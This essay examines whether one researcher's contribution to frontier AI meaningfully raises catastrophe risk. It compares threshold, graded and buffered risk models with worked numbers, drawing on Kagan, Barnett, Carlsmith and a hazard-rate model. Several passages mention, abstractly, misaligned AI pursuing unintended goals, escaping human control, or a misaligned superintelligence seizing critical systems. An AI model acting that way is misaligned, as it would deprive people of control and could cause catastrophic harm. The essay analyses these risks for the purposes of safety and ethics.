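# Whether AI catastrophe risk rises smoothly, in thresholds or with buffers, and what that makes of one contributor's share

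## How one contribution could lead to a catastrophe

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. Many researchers, including some who run the labs, think more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI.

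If a catastrophe happens, no single person will have caused it. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton remembers perhaps a hundred people in the world working on ideas like his a few decades ago, and puts the number now in the hundreds of thousands (Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Each of them can say "my part is too small to matter", and Hinton has said something close to it: "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two" (TMTPost, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025). His first reason for feeling no guilt, though, is that the risks were not apparent to him at the time. In a 2023 interview that Fortune reported, he called the argument that somebody else would have done the work "the normal excuse".

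Companies use the excuse too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote of powerful AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the chance that someone else will build it anyway.

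The argument that one person's contribution makes no difference combines two claims, that the contribution is small and that someone else would supply it anyway. Philosophers have mostly studied the first, as a collective action problem. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a village that lives off a small lake. One fish more or less seems to make no difference to the stock, yet if several dozen villagers each take one extra fish, the stock crashes. Whether AI research resembles the lake depends on how each person's contribution affects the risk.

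### Three links

The chain starts with one researcher changing a lab's progress. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs speed up progress, either directly through research and engineering or indirectly through sales, fundraising and the company's general success. Carlsmith makes a similar point about institutions in general, that to a first approximation a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Some employees push the other way. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on the character of its models, hoping to lower the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that a new hire adds to the work done even if the lab would otherwise have hired the next applicant, because the person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, and because high salaries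 and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much one researcher adds to a lab's progress.

Next, the lab's progress changes the frontier. A lab in the lead moves the frontier directly when it trains a better model. A lab further back can move it only by publishing useful results or pressing the leader to hurry, and may not move it at all. The effect also depends on how rivals respond. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that if one company stopped alone, its competitors would race ahead, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. By September Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. In late November Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic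 had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. If rivals fully offset such a delay, it would not slow the frontier, though it might still make Anthropic's own model safer.

The last link is how the frontier affects the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) measures danger by a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Hazard adds up over time, so a rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. In Gan's model, part of the hazard comes from using a powerful system, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet.

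Hinton's "week or two" does not establish this link, because it measures time rather than risk. If the work only made the same dangers arrive two weeks sooner, with everyone just as well prepared, the total risk would not change. But if it added two weeks of exposure to a risk of 1% a month, it would raise the total by nearly half a percentage point, which is a great deal for one person.

Put together, the links multiply:

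marginal effect = (lab progress per researcher) × (frontier progress per unit of lab progress) × (added probability of catastrophe per unit of frontier progress)

The marginal effect of a contribution is how much the probability of catastrophe changes when that contribution is added or withdrawn. If the contribution acts through a chain of three links and each passes on a tenth of what reaches it, a thousandth gets through. If any link passes on nothing, the marginal effect is zero. Multiplying the fractions in this way works only where risk changes smoothly. Where risk jumps, the last factor must be the chance that this particular contribution sets off the jump.

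### The response curve

Most of the disagreement is about the shape of the last link. This link is a response curve, which gives the probability of catastrophe as a function of everyone's total contribution to AI capability. The same capability can be more or less dangerous depending on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects for this reason to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The curve should therefore be read as assuming a fixed level of care, and more care lowers it.

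On one view, the risk of AI catastrophe jumps at a threshold level of capability and changes little on either side of it. On another, the risk rises a little with each advance in capability. Katja Grace gives an example of each in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022).

In the threshold case, a developer can either deploy the largest model to date or cancel the project. The developer believes that a model will become an existential threat at some unknown scale, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model reaches that scale.

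In the graded case, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that moving money and work to AI systems is slowly disempowering humanity, and that this purchase adds slightly to the process. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labour, and that as AI replaces that labour, people lose influence without any AI system having to seize power. Hiring the AI lawyer adds directly to the use of AI, but only indirectly, through the lab's revenue, to its capability.

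Gradual damage can lead to a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller AI harms that wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in both this account and that of Kulveit and colleagues.

A third view is that buffers absorb what one contributor adds. "Buffer" can mean either slack or offset by rivals. Slack is a range in which added contributions change nothing because the system can absorb them. For example, if a lab has booked all its chips until spring, one more good idea joins the queue and doesn't change when the next model comes out. The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that slack in supply chains makes the effect of a single purchase far smaller than the average effect per purchase. Offset by rivals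 is the part of one lab's change in effort that competitors undo by changing their own, which can happen even without slack.

Slack adds flat stretches to the curve that relates contributions to risk, while an offset leaves the curve unchanged and reduces how far a contribution moves everyone along it. An offset can also be negative, when rivals move in the same direction as the lab that changed course. In Gan's race model, for instance, when one lab holds back, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

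### A thousand contributions

To compare the shapes with numbers, suppose 1,000 equal contributions together raise the probability of catastrophe from zero to 10%. The real workforce is larger, since more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a single statement on slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026). The 10% is within the range of estimates from people in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, and an estimate by Amodei of 10 to 25%.

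The average effect is the total change in probability divided by the number of contributions. Here it is 10 percentage points divided by 1,000, which is 0.01 points, or one chance in 10,000. The marginal effect depends on the shape of the curve, though the average does not, and a contributor deciding whether to withdraw needs to know the marginal effect.

If the curve is a straight line, the two match, and each contribution adds 0.01 points. If we add up hazard instead of probability, the line bends slightly, because a catastrophe can happen only once. The first contribution then adds about 0.0105 points and the last about 0.0095, a difference too small to matter at this level of risk.

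Now suppose the curve has one threshold. It is equally likely to lie at any of the 1,000 contributions, and crossing it raises the probability of catastrophe by the full 10 points. If one contributor withdraws, the total falls to 999, which helps only if the threshold lies at the thousandth contribution. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000, and a thousandth of 10 points is again 0.01 points. The result is the same if crossing the threshold makes catastrophe certain but the threshold has only a 10% chance of lying among the first 1,000 contributions, because a tenth of a thousandth is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 points. This is the core of Kagan's argument that a small chance of setting off a large harm can match the average effect.

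This result depends on the threshold being equally likely to lie at any of the thousand contributions. An engineer who can't locate the threshold may still have good evidence that it is nowhere near, although *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns engineers off the labs partly because nobody can know where the precipice is. Suppose the contributors are 99% sure that the threshold lies between the 400th and 600th contributions, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other 799 places. If all thousand go ahead, one person's withdrawal makes a difference only if the threshold is exactly at the thousandth contribution, and the chance of that is about 1 in 80,000. Withdrawing therefore lowers the risk by about 0.000125 percentage points, an eightieth of the average effect. This is called overdetermination, because the other contributions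 are enough to cause the harm without any given one. Each contributor can truthfully say that withdrawing would change almost nothing, even though together they have added 10 percentage points of risk.

If the threshold is far ahead, perhaps at the 5,000th contribution, each contribution's marginal effect is also close to zero. But then the first thousand contributions together add hardly any risk, so there is little for anyone to excuse.

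In the last case, risk again rises in a straight line, but rivals make up 90% of whatever one contributor withholds. The frontier then loses only a tenth of the amount withheld, so the effect on risk is 0.001 points. If rivals instead cut back by half the amount withheld, an offset of minus 50%, the effect would be 0.015 points.

The last column of the table assumes that the catastrophe kills all of roughly eight billion people.

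| Assumption | Effect of one withdrawal (percentage points) | As a chance | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| One threshold, equally likely anywhere | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| One threshold, almost certainly passed long ago | 0.000125 | 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 |
| Straight line, 90% offset by rivals | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |

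### What "negligible" can mean

Someone who calls a contribution negligible may mean that it is a small share of the total. In the example, that share is 0.1% in every row of the table, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Kagan rejects dividing a collective harm by the number of people involved, arguing that a person's share has no particular connection to what that person's act changes. His objection implies that a tiny share does not excuse anyone, and also that belonging to a group that does great harm does not by itself show that a member's act made things worse.

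Or the contributor may mean that the expected harm is small in absolute terms. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability, and it is hard to keep small when eight billion lives are at stake. Even contributors who are 99% sure that the threshold is far behind them face 10,000 expected deaths. Expected-value reasoning doesn't let them ignore chances this slim because, as Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, it has no minimum probability below which a chance drops out of the sum. To bring the expected harm down to an ordinary level, the contributor needs a link that passes on virtually none of the contribution's effect, and good evidence that it does so.

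People often seem to be comparing the risk with their own benefit, and the excuse is much stronger on that comparison. If risk rises in a straight line, a contributor personally faces one extra chance in 10,000 of dying, which many people would accept for a good career. Other people bear nearly all the remaining risk. Labs are in a similar position. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a developer that slows down to invest in safety directly loses ground to competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large.

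AI Impacts' customer saves $9,900 and is not willing to give that up to slightly reduce a harm spread over everyone. Its developer values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as a career. Even at ten times, a 1% chance of losing that future would matter only as much as losing a tenth of a career, so the developer deploys if calling off the project means losing the whole career. The developer would call it off only if they valued the future at more than a hundred careers. Counted in lives, as in the table, the 1% chance is 80 million expected deaths.

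## Sharp thresholds and the small chance of crossing one

In debates about eating meat, philosophers worked out how to weigh a small chance of a very large harm. Peter Singer, in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), and Alastair Norcross, in 2004, both argued that shoppers should count the small chance that a purchase makes a large difference to how many animals a farm raises. They were replying to the thought that no shopper does any harm, since one purchase almost never affects that number. Kagan later set out the reply step by step.

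### Buying a chicken

Buying a chicken that is already dead can cause harm only by affecting the butcher's next order. In Kagan's simplified example, the butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 leads a farm to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

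The expected harm of one purchase doesn't depend on the size of the crate. If every Tth purchase triggers T units of harm, one purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering them. Its expected harm is 1/T × T, or one unit, which is also the average harm per purchase. Kagan doesn't know what T is at a real supermarket, and doesn't need to. The threshold can also be approximate, as when a butcher reorders after selling about 25 birds.

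Kagan then corrects this story. Suppose customers buy 67 chickens in a day. The 50th buyer sets off the second order, but if that buyer had not bought one, the next buyer would have set it off instead. So whether a buyer makes a difference depends on the day's total. If it is an exact multiple of 25, any one of the buyers could have prevented an order by abstaining, and otherwise none of them could. Each buyer's chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25. The same correction applies to AI. A lab that trains the first catastrophic model may have made no difference, if a rival would have trained one a month later. And if everyone's contributions together were only just enough to produce the model, a contributor who left the field years earlier made as much difference as the people who trained it.

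The result depends on three premises. The thresholds repeat, so the next one is never far away. The buyer doesn't know how close the count is to the next threshold. The jump is proportional to the gap between thresholds. For example, a butcher who orders half as often orders twice as much each time, because otherwise the shop would run out of meat or fill up with rotting stock.

Kagan also considers a buyer who knows that the purchase won't cross a threshold. In this imagined case, a caller proves to the buyer that orders go out only at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The 67th purchase triggers no order, so its expected harm is zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, has no objection to it.

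This ignorance is common when thresholds repeat. If a shop sells between 500 and 1,500 chickens a week, about 40 multiples of 25 lie in that range, so a buyer can have quite definite views about which totals are likely and still have roughly a 1-in-25 chance of landing on a multiple.

### One threshold, crossed once

Human extinction can happen only once, so there may be only one threshold. There is also no one in the butcher's role to keep the size of the jump in proportion to the number of contributions needed to cause it. Of the three premises, only contributors' ignorance of where the threshold lies still holds, and it now matters exactly what they believe about its location.

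Suppose contributions have pushed AI capability up to a level C, and crossing the threshold raises the probability of catastrophe by an amount J. A contribution of size c makes the difference only if the threshold lies in the last stretch, between C − c and C. For a small contribution, the chance of that is about f(C) × c. Here f is the probability density of the threshold, which means the chance, per unit of capability, that it lies at a given level. So:

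marginal effect ≈ f(C) × c × J

The average effect of a contribution of that size is (F(C) ÷ C) × c × J, where F(C) is the chance that the threshold lies anywhere below C. The average and marginal effects are equal if the threshold is equally likely to lie at any level up to C. The marginal effect is larger if the threshold is more likely to lie at the present level than at a typical level already passed, and smaller if it is less likely.

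In the example of 1,000 contributions, near-certainty that the threshold was long past cut the marginal effect to an eightieth of the average. The marginal effect can also be larger than the average. Suppose the contributors think there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies among the last 50 contributions and a 50% chance that it lies among the first 950. The chance that it lies exactly at the thousandth is then 1 in 100. One withdrawal lowers the risk by 0.1 points, ten times the average, and averts 8 million expected deaths.

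Most people have a single best guess about where the danger starts and assign less probability to a level the further it is from that guess. The probability density then rises until the frontier reaches the best guess, so anyone who contributes before that point has a marginal effect at or above the average, although both may be tiny if the danger is far off. People can claim to be doing less than the average only if they think the frontier is already well past the most likely danger point.

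The risk from each contribution can also rise as contributions accumulate. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 1,000 contributions, and crossing it causes a catastrophe at once. The first contribution has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crossing it. If 900 contributions pass safely, the threshold must be among the remaining 100, so the next one has a 1-in-100 chance. The rise is much smaller if the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of 5,000 contributions. The chance then starts at 1 in 5,000 and reaches only 1 in 4,100 by the 901st contribution. If the catastrophe would follow years after the crossing, survival is weaker evidence that the threshold still lies ahead, because it might already have been crossed.

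### The deciding vote

The nearest everyday parallel is an election, which has only one threshold. Many philosophers think the chance of casting the deciding vote is far too small to justify voting. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that in a competitive election this chance is usually at least one divided by the number of citizens.

In one example, a million other people vote and the favourite, Daisy, has a 10% chance of losing. Barnett assumes that when favourites lose, they lose by less than ten percentage points at least half the time. Barnett also assumes that a tie is at least as likely as any particular losing result, because it is closer to what the polls predict. The first assumption gives at least a 5% chance that Daisy gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible results, and the second assumption makes a tie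 at least as likely as any other, so the chance of a tie is at least 5% divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In general, if u is the chance that the favourite loses and N is the number of citizens, the chance of a decisive vote is at least 10u/N.

A decisive vote either makes or breaks a tie, so it is worth half of what is at stake. If the better candidate would benefit citizens by b on average, the expected social benefit of one vote is at least b/2, however large the country.

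The pessimists got their tiny estimates of a vote's value from a different model, which is overconfident about the vote total. In an example by the philosopher Jason Brennan, each of 122 million voters independently has a 50.5% chance of choosing the better candidate, whose victory is worth $33 billion. One vote then has an expected value of $4.77 × 10^(−2650). When Barnett changes 50.5% to 50%, the expected value rises to more than a million dollars. With so many independent votes, the better candidate's share is almost certain to be very close to 50.5%, so Brennan's model makes an upset practically impossible, even though real polls are often off by a point or two.

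An AI researcher who says that one contribution can't matter may be making the same mistake. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 contributions, the contributors think they have probably passed the threshold but leave a 10% chance that it is still ahead. Half of that 10% falls within the next 100 contributions, and levels become less likely the further they are from the best guess. The threshold is then at least as likely to lie at the thousandth contribution as at any of the next 100, so the chance that it lies there is at least 5% divided by 100, or 1 in 2,000. The average over the contributions already made is 90% divided by 1,000, or about 1 in 1,100. A 10% doubt therefore keeps the marginal effect above half of the average. For the marginal effect to fall to an eightieth of the average, contributors would have to be nearly certain that they had passed the threshold.

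Voters have better evidence than AI researchers for the first assumption, that half the doubt lies close by. Barnett could check it against US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, in which polling favourites lost 12 times and all but one of them came within ten points. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the assumption is much less well supported there.

Polls can also show that a race is too far from the threshold for a vote to be worth casting. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) describes a voter in a safe state where the favourite has well over a 99% chance of winning. Hedden likewise concedes that consequentialism doesn't always require voting when the race isn't close. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, agree with Barnett that the usual dismissal of voting was too hasty, but doubt that the argument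 justifies voting as often as it appears to.

### When the threshold moves

Unlike an election, AI development doesn't end on a fixed date. If the threshold stayed where it was and total contributions kept growing, the world would eventually cross it whatever one contributor did. Withdrawing would only delay the crossing, and the value of that delay would depend on how people used the time.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* offers a simple model of such a threshold. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe as long as the capability frontier stays within the safety range. Safety research extends the range, so the threshold rises over time.

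Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where parts of the walls are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that can melt the slime safely but slowly, and only a weak flashlight for finding the slime. The lamp stands for safety research and the flashlight for evaluating risk. The explorers also need to be able to stand still until the slime has melted.

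Carlsmith acknowledges that the model simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity and safety as a yes-or-no matter. The second simplification matters little, since one can draw the line at any level of risk, such as a 1% chance of disaster. A bigger complication is that developers have different safety ranges, so a careful developer can stay within its own range while another exceeds its range.

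In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the model to argue that speed itself is dangerous. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before newer ones replace it. They will therefore have made less safety progress by the time any given level of capability arrives. On this view, a contribution to capability mostly changes when a level is reached, and it does harm if safety is less advanced at that earlier date.

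People who favour racing reply that safety research depends on capable systems, both as objects of study and increasingly as researchers. Acceleration would do no harm if the safety range rose exactly in step with the frontier, but that seems unlikely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of the protection against catastrophe is social, such as legislation and agreements between states, and that these processes can't be sped up at will. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, how much time they have still matters.

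To estimate how much one month matters, suppose the world avoids catastrophe if safety research is ready for a dangerous level of AI capability before developers reach it. Suppose also that the gap between those two dates follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 24 months. Safety research is then as likely to be late as early, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the dates fall within two years of each other.

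Speeding up capability by one month changes the order only if safety would otherwise have been ready less than a month before the dangerous systems. The density at the centre of a normal curve is about 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, which here is 24 months. That gives 0.0166 per month, so one month of acceleration has about a 1.7% chance of changing the order. The chance that safety comes too late rises from 50% to 51.7%.

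If safety work that arrives late leads to catastrophe one time in five, the starting risk is 10%, and the extra month adds about 0.33 percentage points. A single day adds about 0.011 points, roughly the average effect of one contribution in the example of 1,000. Hinton's two weeks would have a nearly 0.8% chance of flipping the order, provided safety research didn't also move forward by two weeks.

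The 24 months is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Expected timing of safety | Standard deviation | Chance that one month of acceleration flips the order |
|---|---|---|
| Same date as the dangerous capability | 24 months | 1.7% |
| 24 months late | 24 months | 1.0% |
| 72 months late | 24 months | 0.02% |
| Same date as the dangerous capability | 6 months | 6.6% |
| 24 months late | 6 months | 0.002% |

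Expecting safety to be two years late barely lowers the contributor's chance of crossing the threshold, as long as the uncertainty is just as large. The chance becomes negligible only for someone who is confident that the race is already lost or already won. If safety is 72 months early on average, with a standard deviation of 24 months, the chance is again about 0.02%.

The calculation also assumes that progress in safety research depends only on how much time passes. If half of that progress comes from having more capable systems, a month of acceleration removes only half a month of preparation, and the 1.7% falls to about 0.8%. Safety work also offsets acceleration. Someone who brings both dates forward by a month doesn't change which comes first, so a lab's effect depends on the difference between what it adds to capability and what it adds to safety.

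Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if the first human-level systems arrive safely, misalignment or misuse could cause a catastrophe long afterwards, when models are stronger or different people control them. If so, each new level of capability has its own pair of dates. The thresholds would then repeat somewhat as they do in Kagan's shop, except that the first disaster would end the series.

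### Does the argument tell anyone what to do?

Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, argue that threshold reasoning can't support firm general rules for or against taking part. They adapt a thought experiment of Norcross's in which a restaurant can flavour its chocolate mousse only by torturing puppies. One firm tortures a puppy for every 10 orders, and a more efficient firm tortures one for every 100,000. Ordering from the first is wrong if a puppy's suffering outweighs 10 times the extra pleasure of the mousse over a vegan dessert, but ordering from the second is wrong only if it outweighs 100,000 times that pleasure. They add that an average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month, similar to the chance that an order at the second firm leads to a puppy being tortured, and we don't usually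 tell people to stop driving.

Aylsworth and Pham's more realistic model is a burger chain. A steer yields 570 pounds of beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers before waste, so one customer has roughly a 1-in-4,560 chance of affecting whether the chain slaughters another steer. That chance hardly depends on the number of customers. For chicken sandwiches it would be about one in two or three. If growth hormones made steers heavier, the chance would fall and buying a burger would become slightly more acceptable. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the moral verdict depends on incidental facts like these, and that anyone who wants a categorical rule must look beyond act consequentialism.

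This is a fair point against deriving a rule such as "never work at an AI lab" from thresholds alone, but it doesn't show that expected harm differs from average harm. At the efficient restaurant, the average and expected harm per order are both a hundred-thousandth of a puppy, which is small enough that the pleasure might outweigh it. With eight billion lives at stake, the average harm is rarely that small. A driver with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing one person causes 0.00001 expected deaths a month, while an average contributor among the 1,000 causes 800,000.

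Hedden gives a similar reply about buying chicken. If one bird's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if the purchase adds, in expectation, only about a hundredth of one bird's suffering. A precise estimate is needed only when the expected harm and the benefit are close in size.

Some people feel that chances this small don't count. Barnett answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which nuclear engineers ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If there are many reactors with many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, a disaster will come fairly soon. The same could happen in a field where hundreds of thousands of researchers each ignore a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

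Another reply does not require that one's own act make the difference. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies evidential decision theory, on which the right act is the one that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. People who think alike tend to choose alike, so one voter's decision to turn out is evidence that similar voters will turn out too. This can justify voting even in a safe state. A researcher's decision to leave a lab would likewise be partly evidence about what colleagues with similar views will do. But many philosophers hold that only what an act causes should matter, and on that view the correlation gives no further reason to act.

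The strongest objection in the case of AI is that contributors can know enough to rule out making a difference. Budolfson gives the example of a T-shirt maker whose print run changes only at a sales figure far above normal demand, so a buyer can know that one purchase won't affect it. Hedden replies that neither real shoppers nor industry experts know anything like this about the chicken trade. Hedden adds that better evidence usually lowers the expected effect of an act, because the count is usually nowhere near a threshold, but raises it enormously in the rare case where the count is right at one. If AI researchers learned exactly where the threshold was, they would probably find that no single withdrawal could change anything. But they might find that the frontier had only just reached it, in which case any one of them could have prevented the crossing by withdrawing.

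## Risk that rises with every advance

If risk is graded, each stronger AI system adds a little danger, much as each extra kilometre of driving adds a little to the chance of a crash. The natural measure of such risk is the hazard rate, and Gan gives an equation for how it depends on what developers do.

### Level, speed and knowledge

In Gan's model the frontier has a capability F. It starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard rate along the way is:

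hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is what Gan calls state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use, since it may pursue goals its developers never intended. The next term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger, unfamiliar model. It equals the danger per unit of capability gained, k(F), times the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards.

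State hazard builds up over time, while step hazard comes with each advance, however slowly it is made. Taking a year instead of a month to move from one level of capability to the next therefore doesn't reduce step hazard by itself, and it adds eleven months of state hazard. Slowing down lowers the risk only if people learn something about safety in the meantime.

Gan fills in the equation with illustrative numbers, partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the frontier goes from 0 to 1 on the capability scale in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, half from each kind. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the scale, which the frontier crosses in only the last three months because AI is by then speeding up AI research. Safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge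 a month, or about 1.03 a year, so a model that arrives a year later has about a third of the hazard it otherwise would (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36).

### The value of a month

With a month's delay, developers reach every later level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they are also exposed for longer to the systems they already have. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month. It equals H′(x)/τ(x), where x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, H′(x) is the hazard added per unit of x, and τ(x) is the number of months saved per unit of x. At full speed, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. In that total, extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 0.108 and longer exposure raises it by about 0.026.

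The effect of a one-month pause depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose everyone pauses capability research for a month at the start, while safety research continues and the stock of chips stops growing. With Gan's numbers, the wait adds only about 0.002 of hazard because the models are still fairly weak, while the extra knowledge removes about 8% of the 1.39 of hazard that lies ahead, or 0.11. Just before the end of the 18 months, state hazard is about 0.6 a month and almost no later hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From around month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes. This reversal depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, for example because such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. If the danger continued, the knowledge from a late pause would remain useful.

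A month of delay can also increase risk at any pace of research. In Gan's calibration, this happens if safety researchers learn nothing, because delay then only prolongs exposure. It also happens if the danger per month is the same at every level of capability and training new models carries no risk of its own. Slowing down then only adds months of the same danger, even if safety research is making progress.

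Less extreme assumptions can reduce the value of a month's delay without making it negative. If the whole journey takes 9 months at full speed instead of 18, with the same 75% risk, each month is more dangerous. The loss from exposure rises from 2.6% to 6.4% while the knowledge benefit hardly changes, so the value of a month's delay falls to about 4.6%. The calibration also assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever models researchers have to study. If they learned mostly from stronger models, as people who favour racing argue, delay would be worth less. In this model, a contributor who speeds up the frontier does harm only if delay has positive value, so these assumptions matter more than the exact size of the contribution.

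### From hazard to probability

Hazard is not yet probability. Since P = 1 − e^(−H), the probability of survival is e^(−H). A small extra hazard ΔH multiplies survival by e^(−ΔH), which is close to 1 − ΔH. The world therefore loses a fraction ΔH of whatever chance of survival it had:

marginal effect ≈ (1 − P) × ΔH

When the baseline probability of catastrophe is 75%, added hazard raises that probability by only a quarter of the amount added. This is because the extra danger matters only in the 25% of cases where nothing else has caused a catastrophe. One month's delay at full speed removes 8.3% in hazard, which lowers the probability by about 2 percentage points. Gan also considers a 25% baseline, where a month's delay removes only 1.7% in hazard. The probability then falls by three quarters of that amount, or about 1.3 points, so the two cases differ much less in probability than in hazard.

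This saturation is a mild form of overdetermination. The table shows how strong it gets if the hazard builds up evenly over all contributions.

| Baseline probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard | Effect of 0.01 more hazard (percentage points) | Marginal effect as a share of the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.75 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 69% |
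| 75% | 1.39 | 0.25 | 46% |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.01 | 5% |

In the example where contributors had almost certainly passed the threshold, one withdrawal had an eightieth of the average effect. With graded risk, the effect of one withdrawal would be that far below average only if the baseline risk were about 99.8%.

Even with saturation, one contributor can do more harm if pessimists are right about the total risk than if optimists are. Suppose again that 1,000 people contribute equally, but that together they bring the probability of catastrophe to 75% instead of 10%. The last contribution then adds 0.035 percentage points, or about 2.8 million expected deaths with eight billion lives at stake. In the 10% case it adds 0.0095 points. The difference arises because each contribution carries about 13 times as much hazard in the 75% case. The last contributor's effect is proportional to H × e^(−H),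 where H is the cumulative hazard. It peaks when H is 1, which corresponds to a 63% probability of catastrophe, and drops below its level in the 10% case only when catastrophe is more than 97% likely.

An added hazard also does more damage when others are more careful. If the rest of the field's care lowered the baseline risk from 75% to 25%, the same hazard would do three times as much damage, because the chance of survival it reduces would have risen from 25% to 75%.

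The reasoning so far assumes that the 75% risk comes from a hazard of known size. Someone might instead be 75% sure that nobody can control advanced AI and 25% sure that controlling it is easy. A little more capability research would then not change the risk in either case, because catastrophe is certain in one and there is no hazard in the other. So two people who both put the risk at 75% can reach very different estimates of how much a little more research adds to it, depending on how much probability they give to worlds in which the outcome is still open.

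### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Gan has in mind AI systems that fail catastrophically or escape human control. Kasirzadeh calls an abrupt, large-scale event of this kind decisive. In such an event, one misaligned superintelligence can reach nearly every system people depend on, and its power grows faster than anyone can respond. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many different AI systems each do smaller harm to some part of the economy, politics or the military, and these harms worsen one another until society can no longer correct itself.

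Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake material has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and household devices have given criminals countless ways into computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

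One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That connectedness is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think the survivors could never recover, which is what would make it a catastrophe in the sense used here.

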